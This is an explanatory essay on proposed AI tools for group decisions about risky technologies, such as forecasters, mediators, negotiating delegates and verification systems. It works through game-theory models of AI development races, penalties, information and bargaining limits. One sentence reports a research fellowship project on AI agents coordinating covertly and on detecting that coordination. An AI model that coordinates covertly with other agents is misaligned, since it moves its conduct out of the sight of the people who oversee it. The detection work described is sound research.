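# AI-supported collective decisions about risky technologies

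## How groups decide about risky technologies, and which AI tools are proposed to help

Risky technologies are those whose development or release could cause large, widespread or irreversible harm. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI are the standard examples. No single body decides whether, when and how the world gets them. Researchers choose what to investigate and publish; companies choose what to build and sell; governments fund research, regulate it and sign treaties about it; and members of the public vote, buy, protest or do nothing. One of these groups can easily undo what another has decided. In 1996 the United States barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg describes how private funders continued to support the research and individual US states funded it to keep it from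 moving abroad.

Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* that many, if not all, catastrophic risks depend on how well human groups perform. In a pandemic, for example, households must change their habits, laboratories must divide up research, and governments must coordinate their policies. Since about 2020, a fairly small community of researchers has proposed that AI could help such groups make better decisions and keep to them.

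### Judging, agreeing, keeping to it

The work of deciding divides into three tasks, and a group can do well at one and fail at the next.

To control a risky technology together, groups have to judge the risk, agree on a response and keep to the agreement. The spread of lead in the environment became a public concern partly because one scientist, Clair Patterson, built a network of people worried about it, whose research and outreach eventually moved scientific societies and then international organisations. In 1995 states adopted a United Nations protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before anyone had used such a weapon in battle. The Red Cross called it the first advance ban of its kind since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The treaties on chemical weapons have an organisation to enforce them, but the treaty on biological weapons has none. Even so, some states have acquired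 and used chemical weapons, while Sandberg thinks a strong taboo has so far held biological weapons back.

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons in a group before it decides, during which members may change their minds. Aggregation combines many individual judgements into one group judgement, by voting, averaging or drafting a statement. The simplest method takes the median of experts' estimates, while more complex ones give more weight to people with a good record or let participants bet on the outcome. Deliberation can make aggregation less reliable. Yang and Sandberg report experiments in which discussion made groups more accurate and others in which it made them less accurate, because members copied one another and the group lost their independent information.

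Coordination means that separate parties choose actions that fit together, such as all pausing, when the best choice for each depends on what the others do. For example, a laboratory might gladly pause if its rivals did, but otherwise race. Verification means checking whether parties to an agreement are keeping it.

Yang and Sandberg warn against treating every collective failure as a failure of coordination. Models of coordination usually have a few types of player and fixed rules, and they direct attention to disasters that a group might avoid. They are less useful for understanding how a group can come to know more than any of its members does. For example, the members of a scientific community may between them have all the evidence of a danger but never put it together, even if their interests don't conflict.

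### The proposed tools

The fullest catalogue of tools is *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

Forecasting and fact-checking tools could help groups judge risks. A forecasting tool would let anyone type in a question and get back a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. A fact-checking tool would trace a claim to its origin, add context where the claim misleads, and record how often a given company, official or pundit has been right.

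Mediation and facilitation tools would help a group agree. An AI mediator reads members' views and drafts statements or proposals the group might endorse, as the Habermas Machine did in experiments published in 2024. An AI facilitator joins a live discussion to guide it, for example by summarising or prompting quiet members. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that would interview 3 to 300 people privately, map where they agree and disagree, propose a next step, and revise it when people complain.

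When the parties have opposed interests, the proposal is to have AI delegates negotiate for them. An AI delegate speaks or bargains on behalf of one person or party. It would ask whoever it represents what matters most to them, then bargain with the other side's delegate through a neutral system that receives confidential information from both sides without revealing it to either. It would then bring back a deal for approval.

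Tools for verification and structured transparency are meant to help with the last task, keeping to the agreement. An AI inspector could go through a laboratory's confidential records and report only whether the laboratory had kept its promise. Structured transparency is the wider idea of revealing one needed fact, such as compliance, while keeping the underlying information private. Citizens could use it to audit a government agency whose files have to stay secret.

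Forethought also writes about AI systems that act on a hazard directly, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or automating AI safety research. These systems may matter a great deal, but they don't change how people make decisions.

### How the idea developed

The earliest idea behind these proposals is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Bostrom thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, and that even one breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But he argued that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order, so they should try to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones,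 especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

The same passage has the germ of the later proposals. Among the technologies most worth promoting Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, on the ground that they could make people smarter "individually and collectively" and make regulation easier to enforce. (Later writers often credit a 2014 work of his for the concept, as Sandberg does.)

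Sandberg argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters, because vaccines had no strong reason to come after long-range sea voyages and would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World if they had come earlier. He sorts protective technologies into those that make another technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it. *Differential technology development*, a working paper that overlaps with his chapter, uses low-emission energy as its model because governments have deliberately favoured some energy technologies to reduce the harm from others. In a later version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the principle could guide research funders, regulators and companies, and identify synthetic biology and AI as promising areas for it. Tools for collective decisions do not fit easily into Sandberg's categories, because they act on the people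 choosing and protect only if those people choose well.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, began a different line of work with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They observed that AI research had mostly gone into making individual systems more intelligent, and they proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They named four things cooperation needs. In preparing for a pandemic, for example, governments must understand one another well enough to split the costs in a way that all of them find fair. They must communicate honestly about embarrassing matters such as an outbreak, and make commitments that hold under the pressure to hoard supplies in a crisis. They also need institutions competent and legitimate enough to run the joint effort.

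Dafoe and colleagues did not expect the field to work on global problems first, and much of their paper concerns cooperation between machines, such as self-driving cars. That emphasis has lasted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 fellows, and the projects it describes include one on how AI agents coordinate covertly and another on detecting that coordination.

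Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt brought the two lines together in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). They applied differential development's concern with timing to AI tools for foresight and coordination, as well as to tools aimed at particular hazards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also listed AI tools for collective decision-making among the things to start building immediately. That summer, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. In September, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with large social benefits, published *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. Forethought's design sketches, published in February 2026, shifted the emphasis from arguing for the tools to describing them in enough detail that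 somebody might build one.

### The argument for building them now

Put as premises, the case that Forethought and 80,000 Hours share runs roughly like this.

1. Groups make disastrous decisions largely because they fail to foresee what is coming or fail to coordinate on a response.
2. Some AI tools would reduce both kinds of failure.
3. People can bring these tools forward, often without needing anyone else's consent.
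4. When AI is advancing fast, even a small gain in timing can decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant for.

So people who worry about existential risk should put serious effort into building the tools and getting them into use.

80,000 Hours supports its opening premise with the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists, the feeble response to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that every side came to regret. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often fight, even when a settlement would leave them all better off, because they have trouble sharing information or making promises the other side can believe. These are close to the problems a verification tool would need to solve. But better forecasts alone would not have done much in the climate case, because people with power disregarded the forecasts they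 had.

The central empirical claim, that AI tools would reduce these failures, was still largely unproven in 2025. Forethought's tables list ways the tools *might* help. In its later sketches of coordination technology, Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation does not exist yet.

Forethought lists several ways to get these tools built sooner. Developers can collect training data for a neglected task, such as records of past errors of judgement, or write tests that measure how well a system negotiates. They can build software around an existing model to improve its performance on the task. They can persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to devote some of it to these applications, and they can work on practical obstacles such as poor interfaces, privacy worries and unprepared institutions. 80,000 Hours adds a precedent. Scientists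 had proven the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. This shows that a useful product can go unbuilt for years, but not whether a few outsiders could have shortened the wait.

One team can write a verification tool "without anyone else's consent", but the tool verifies nothing until rival laboratories agree to submit to it. Adoption is therefore a coordination problem, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) suggests why it could be slow. Nuclear safety and similar fields built up trust over decades of practice, usually after some event had focused attention on the risks, whereas AI governance would have to build its capacity to coordinate before any such event.

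The premise about timing depends more on the order in which technologies arrive than on how fast they arrive. Companies and states can settle their commitments in advance if verification becomes reliable a few months before a dangerous capability appears, but there may be little left to agree on if it becomes reliable a few months afterward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that can replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. If so, decisions that used to take years would have to be made in months, and a lead of a few months would be valuable. The premise is much less convincing for someone who expects much slower progress, though the tools might still be useful.

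Forethought recommended in 2025 that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field immediately focus on such applications, and thought the share could sensibly exceed half later. That figure also covers tools aimed at particular hazards. 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred people, "particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial" ones, to work on decision-making tools. It calls the area immature, warns that some of the work will achieve nothing or do harm, and allows that it may be underrating the idea. By its own account, its profile draws extensively on Forethought's essay, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation.

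Forethought's own enthusiasm is also limited. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists eight projects in rough order of how much they excite the organisation, with tools for collective reasoning fifth and tools for coordination sixth. In its coordination sketches, Forethought says it is not yet confident which parts of the field are best, and warns that the same tools could help a small group plot a coup.

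### Would the market build them anyway?

These tools may be built whether or not anyone worries about catastrophe, because AI companies are spending billions on systems that reason well and many customers would pay for better forecasts or quicker negotiations. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes three ways that effort spent on the tools now could achieve little. Charitable money might only displace work that investors would have paid for, automation might later make the work easy to repeat, or the technology might change so much that the work is wasted, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived.

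They reply that markets take time to adjust, perhaps a year or two, and that a temporary lead can be enough if it comes at a critical moment. They also reply that markets have gaps. Traders will pay for price forecasts, but 80,000 Hours sees much less commercial pressure to forecast other things or to build tools for reasoning about ethics. It adds that waiting could mean getting good tools only after AI has reached human level in every area, which might be too late to avoid a catastrophe.

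The second reply seems to me the stronger for some tools than for others.

Commercial facilitation services already exist, and Forethought cites Chord as an example. But a system for verifying an agreement between rival AI laboratories would have only a few possible buyers, and some of them might prefer it not to work.

### Would the work speed up dangerous AI?

The other worry is that building these tools speeds up the AI development they are meant to help people prepare for. New applications attract attention and investment to AI in general. Some also contribute directly to dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours notes that a system excellent at forecasting could help another system plan, and AI systems that plan very well are among those it fears most. The concern predates the current proposals. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) endorsed work on cooperative AI on condition that it did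 not advance AI's general capabilities too much.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that the effect on the pace of AI depends on the application. They consider automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress. It might add a little to the hype, but it might also draw talented people away from more central work, so its net effect is probably very small. Other applications, such as automated research, could have a real effect, and for these the benefit of having the tool sooner has to be weighed against the benefit of having more time. They don't quantify either benefit, and they acknowledge that people disagree about how bad a speed-up would be. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction, preferring fact-checking to anything that relies on strategic planning or persuasion, and points out that a few small projects add very little to the billions already going into AI. These arguments are persuasive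 for mediators and fact-checkers, but less so for forecasting, a leading example of a helpful tool that 80,000 Hours itself connects with dangerous planning.

Bostrom's definition includes both slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating useful ones, but Forethought concentrates on accelerating. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that slowing a technology meets opposition from everyone who wants it, and that if one developer holds back another may step in, whereas almost nobody objects to a useful new tool. 80,000 Hours agrees that building is easier but sees room for both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to keep slowing down as part of the approach. It accepts that AI can improve political deliberation, but argues that many remedies for catastrophic risk are social, such as good legislation and calmer relations between states, and that a race would take away the time and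 transparency they need.

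## What formal models say about failures to coordinate

People who argue for racing usually assume that two rivals developing advanced AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that assumption. The assumption matters because rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can talk for months and still race, while in a slightly different game a believable message could be enough to prevent the race.

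### Two developers who can pause or race

Suppose two developers are each close to a dangerous capability, and each must choose to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0. The game is an assurance game if the developer who races alone gets 3, and a prisoner's dilemma if it gets 5.

| One developer's payoff | The other pauses | The other races |
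|---|---|---|
| Pause (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, each developer wants to pause if the other will. Let q be the probability that the other pauses. Pausing then has an expected payoff of 4q, and racing has an expected payoff of 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4q ≥ 2 + q, which means q must be at least 2/3. Two developers who would both prefer a mutual pause can therefore end up racing because each is only 60% confident that the other will pause.

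Credible communication can be enough to fix this coordination failure. A bare promise to pause is weak evidence, because even a developer who means to race gains by persuading the other to pause (racing alone yields 3, racing together yields 2). But a developer who expects the other to believe the promise and pause does better by keeping it, since pausing together yields 4 and racing alone yields 3. An AI mediator could collect a promise from each developer to pause if the other does, and announce the promises only once it had both.

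The 2/3 confidence each developer needs that the other will pause also depends on the payoff from pausing alone, which is 0 here. If a developer that paused alone could notice early that the other was racing and restart, raising that payoff to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/2. If falling behind were ruinous and the payoff were −4, the threshold would rise to 6/7.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, which is higher than the 4q from pausing for every possible q. Even a developer who is certain that the other will pause does better by racing. A mediator could draft an agreement that both sides prefer to a race, but each would still have a reason to break it.

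### Which game are developers in?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The exchange is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly give the same answer. Such a firm would rather everyone paused than everyone raced, but it would still race if its rivals paused.

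In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms push a technology forward until each stops for good. Going further raises a firm's profits, takes profits from its rival, and adds to the risk of a disaster that would end profits for both. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The firms can therefore move from something like a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous. Their choices also depend on what they believe about the danger, so forecasting tools that showed both firms good evidence of a high risk could change what each wants to do.

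*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which even a very large potential disaster does not deter developers from deploying too early, contrary to what many people expect. Because the catastrophe falls on everyone, it cancels out when a developer compares its options.

The main question is whether one developer's restraint makes the disaster less likely. If a rival would deploy the same system a month later, a developer that holds back gives up the prize and does very little to prevent the disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop, so stopping reduces the risk somewhat.

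Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. The paper concludes that people may take dangerous risks even without underestimating them, because competition makes the risks more worth taking, in which case better risk estimates alone would not stop them.

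### Detection and penalties

In a prisoner's dilemma, developers will keep a joint pause only if something changes the payoffs. Suppose a monitor has probability d of detecting a developer who breaks the pause, and a detected developer loses F. Breaking a joint pause then gives an average payoff of 5 − dF, while keeping it gives 4, so the pause holds if dF exceeds 1.

A monitor that catches half of all violations therefore needs a penalty greater than 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty greater than 10. A perfect monitor with a penalty of 0.5 does not deter violations. The main limit on verification tools is that they can raise the probability of detection, d, but somebody still has to impose the penalty, F.

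A penalty above the threshold does not always ensure that both developers pause. If the penalty applies to every racer, a developer who expects the other to race gets 2 − dF by racing and 0 by pausing. When dF is between 1 and 2, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, so the penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer needs to trust the other to pause. With dF at 1.5, for example, pausing is the better choice only if the other developer is more than 50% likely to pause. Pausing is better regardless of what the other developer does only when dF exceeds 2.

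False alarms weaken the arrangement further. If the monitor wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability f, the condition becomes (d − f)F > 1, which no penalty can satisfy if the monitor accuses innocent developers as often as guilty ones.

Penalties can come from a court or a regulator. Forethought also sketches automated arbitration, in which the parties deposit money in advance and an AI adjudicator's ruling releases it. Or they can come from the rivals themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms face danger only when the more advanced of them gets ahead of safety. Three patterns appear, depending on how dangerous that is:

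- At low risk, the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- At middling risk, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable.
- At high risk, keeping pace is stable and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, each firm can hold back without a government penalty because it expects the other to race forever if it cheats. But one firm cannot bring about this mutual restraint alone. In one worked example, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it would choose to race.

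The threat works only if rivals find out about cheating in time. AI companies often keep their newest models internal for a while, and in the formal model, a longer delay in detection lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds. At moderate risk, the slowdown survives only if that delay stays below a certain limit.

*Racing to Ruin* describes an exception to the benefits of faster detection. In its model, neither firm knows whether the other is a sensible competitor or a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, both might stop immediately, but quicker detection can prevent this because each firm loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping returns once detection is fast enough, so a partial improvement in monitoring could leave things worse than before.

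### One developer's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three laboratories that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Each gains commercially from arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When the laboratories race in the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

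If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan applies the same reasoning to the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed to audits, but they can still develop AI as fast as they like. Gan's model therefore predicts no slowdown from the accord, since the rewards for speed stay the same. The audits could still lower the risk through safety work.

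The striking figures come from a scenario, and Gan calls them illustrative. The 75% is another group's judgement, and the racing speed is an input that Gan adjusts the model to fit. The direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size. The model also separates two reasons for racing that a verification tool would have to overcome. Gan removes the reasons one at a time and averages the results over the possible orders. On this measure, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, and the danger each laboratory imposes on the others accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

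### The unilateralist's curse

All the failures so far involve developers with competing interests. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes one that arises among people who all want the same thing. When any one member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits tends to decide for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner who thought a few would do little harm released them.

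Suppose that five developers have the same technology and that releasing it would be harmful. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%.

Now suppose that release requires a majority. At least three of the five must make the mistake:

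- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is about 0.9%. Nobody has become wiser or better informed.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the general formula from a model in which each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. When the harm is as large as the typical error, p is about 16%, and with four people the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%. Although adding people makes the group's average estimate more accurate, it also makes the highest estimate more extreme, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

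They propose three remedies. The obvious one is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, and AI facilitators might help with this. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

Another remedy, which needs no communication, is for a person about to act to ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided against acting. It would usually mean that their own estimate is too high, so they should demand a margin of safety. In the simplest version of the model, a person in a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and a person in a group of four only if it exceeds the typical error itself. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation well.

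Their remaining remedy is for people to go along with the group's decision even if they still disagree with it. People might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they cannot contact one another, imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though nobody would accept that rule.

Voting raises difficult questions about who should get a vote. If only those able to release the technology may vote, the electorate excludes anyone who thought it too dangerous to develop. A country that intends to release the technology whatever the result also has a weak claim to a vote on what the others do.

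If everyone must agree, one person's mistake can block a beneficial release, which is the curse in reverse. When each of the five has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a release harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A mediation tool that revises a proposal until nobody objects would give every participant a veto of this kind. The 0.9% chance of a wrong majority vote also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same adviser with a 10% error rate, the vote would go wrong 10% of the time.

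The most serious objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, giving the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes their concession central to its case against the idea.

By the same arithmetic, the critics are sometimes right. If five people each have a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, a majority vote blocks it 68% of the time. If anyone may go ahead alone, somebody does so 92% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies were so deferential that the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them towards a better balance. They suspect that this push is no longer needed in modern science, which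 rewards originality. A good historical average would offer little reassurance about an irreversible release, because the harm from one bad case could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

### When knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Many of the proposed tools would give rivals better information about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which this can backfire.

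In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

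The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with giving up safety. When µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins the race, so a team gains little by giving up safety.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk in cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), or full safety when µ is at least en. If e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams both choose full safety and there is no risk, but with five teams the risk is 60%.

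If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams can be careful, while weak teams cut corners on safety to have a chance of winning. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader can be careful unless its closest rival is so near that the leader must cut corners to stay in front.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these disaster risks for two teams:

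| Enmity and importance of skill | No information | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information. Learning about rivals adds further danger when skill matters a lot or the teams are very hostile. When skill matters little and hostility is moderate, as in the bottom row, public information is safer than private information.

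This is because, with private information, a risky team usually wins only if all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. With public information, a race turns dangerous if just the top two teams are evenly matched, and that remains fairly common.

### How later models revise the result

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only makes winning more likely. In this model, a race is called decisive when a small lead makes winning nearly certain.

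The earlier warning holds in highly decisive races between hostile states. In less decisive races, public information is safer than private information, because neither of two close rivals can guarantee victory by cutting corners. Private information is still never safer than no information. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

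Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would see itself as hopelessly behind and give up. American officials, unable to check the claim, built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Open information might have calmed that race. In the satellite race it had the opposite effect, as the public launch of Sputnik led the United States, a close rival, to speed up. These examples were chosen to fit the theory, so they show how it could work more than how often it does.

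These results conflict less than they seem to with Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency. In the older race model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what they later see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep watching each other, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Information helps when competitors can use it to enforce a bargain, but it can hurt when there is no bargain and they learn only how close the race is. The best verification tool might therefore reveal whether each laboratory is keeping its promise but hide which one is ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can itself prevent the trust an agreement needs.

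Sharing discoveries is different from sharing news about who has them. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their published findings reach foreign rivals. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more selective exchange, in which the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

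### Why parties fight when a deal would be cheaper

James Fearon's 1995 account of war, which 80,000 Hours cites, also applies to contests over technology, including those that never become violent.

Suppose two parties dispute something worth 100. Party A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a fight. Fearon found three ways in which rational leaders could still fail to agree on such a division.

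The parties may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose A has a secret capability that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, while B thinks the chance is 0.5. A will not accept less than 70, and B will not concede more than 60. A could tell B about the capability, but A would make the same claim without it, so B has no reason to believe it. Proving the claim might also ruin the advantage. A trusted inspector that could confirm the capability without revealing how it works would help.

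Commitment problems can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. B could then expect nothing from a fight, so A could reopen the agreement and demand almost the whole 100. B may prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 30. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, a state may attack to stop a rival's technology from shifting the balance of power. Better forecasts could make this worse by letting B see exactly how soon its position will collapse. B needs an arrangement that will still bind A once A is stronger.

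The third cause is an indivisible stake. If A and B cannot split the prize, they cannot agree on a division between 50 and 70. One side could still compensate the other, or they could take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than either could expect from fighting. Because of these alternatives, Fearon thought this cause less important than the others. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so using one can create a commitment problem.

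Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that technology races resemble dividing a prize, since being first could bring a sudden and enormous gain in power. A mediator might still find useful side deals, such as shared access to the benefits, but the prospect of a decisive lead makes any promise to share much harder to believe.

### What no mediator can guarantee

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent worthwhile deals, however able the mediator is. Even a very capable AI mediator therefore cannot always get both sides to tell it the truth in confidence and find every deal worth making.

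Suppose one laboratory wants to pay a rival to delay a release. The delay costs the rival either nothing or $4 million, and only the rival knows which. It is worth either $1 million or $5 million to the buyer, and only the buyer knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Cost to the rival | Worth to the buyer | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
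| $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| $4 million | $1 million | none |

A mediator could ask both sides for their figures and set a price halfway between. A rival with no costs who answers honestly gets either $2.5 million or $0.5 million, an average of $1.5 million. If it claims a cost of $4 million, it loses the deal half the time but otherwise gets $4.5 million, an average of $2.25 million, so it lies. The buyer has the same incentive to understate what the delay is worth. If both lie, the mediator sees a cost of $4 million and a value of $1 million, and the most valuable deal falls through.

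Changing how the price is set doesn't solve this. If every worthwhile deal goes through, a rival with high costs makes a deal half the time and must receive at least $4 million on average when it does, or it would refuse to take part. A rival with no costs could claim to have high costs and make at least $2 million on average, so it must expect at least that much from being honest. By the same reasoning, a buyer who values the delay at $5 million must also expect at least $2 million. Each side has a 50% chance of being the type that must expect this much, so the mediator has to provide an average of at least $1 million + $1 million = $2 million. But the deals create an average of only (5 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = $1.75 million, which leaves the mediator at least $250,000 short.

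Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the general result for cases where the two sides' values are independent and drawn from continuous, overlapping ranges, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. In these cases, no system can at once complete every worthwhile deal, make honesty each side's best strategy, leave both sides free to walk away and operate without outside money. Forethought accepts that such impossibility theorems apply to its proposed mediator, and aims to design one that parties would rarely gain much by misleading.

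The theorem leaves several options. A government or a charity could pay the missing $250,000. The parties could accept a mediator that misses some worthwhile deals, which may still be much better than having none. Or the mediator could check the parties' claims. If it can read the rival's accounts and see that a delay would cost nothing, the rival can no longer lie about it. Checking claims is probably the most important thing AI could add, but it works only for facts that leave a record, and a government's fear of falling behind doesn't show up in any accounts.

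### Which tools fit which failures

| Failure | Tool that could help | What the tool leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game: both would pause but neither trusts the other | Mediator that carries conditional promises; early warning of a breach | Rivals who would never stop; the temptation to wait for the other side to go first |
| Prisoner's dilemma: racing pays whatever the other does | Verification that raises the chance of detection | The need for a penalty large enough that dF exceeds 1, and for someone to impose it |
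| Unilateralist's curse: the most mistaken optimist acts for all | Facilitated discussion; pooled forecasts; voting tools | People who ignore the result; disputes over who may vote; mistakes that everyone shares |
| Race in which close rivals cut corners | Structured transparency that shows compliance but hides who is ahead | The prize for being first; hostility between the teams |
| Private information before a conflict | Inspector that confirms a secret fact without revealing the rest | Bluffs about intentions and anything else it cannot check |
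| Commitment problem: a stronger party will reopen the deal | Continuous verification; deposits that an adjudicator can release | A party that becomes strong enough to ignore both |
| Indivisible stake | Negotiation tool that searches for compensation, turn-taking or lotteries | The loser's willingness to accept the result |
| Misstated interests in bargaining (Myerson–Satterthwaite) | Mediator that can check claims against records | Preferences that leave no record; some worthwhile deals, unless someone pays a subsidy |

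## What past attempts to restrain technologies show about human coordination

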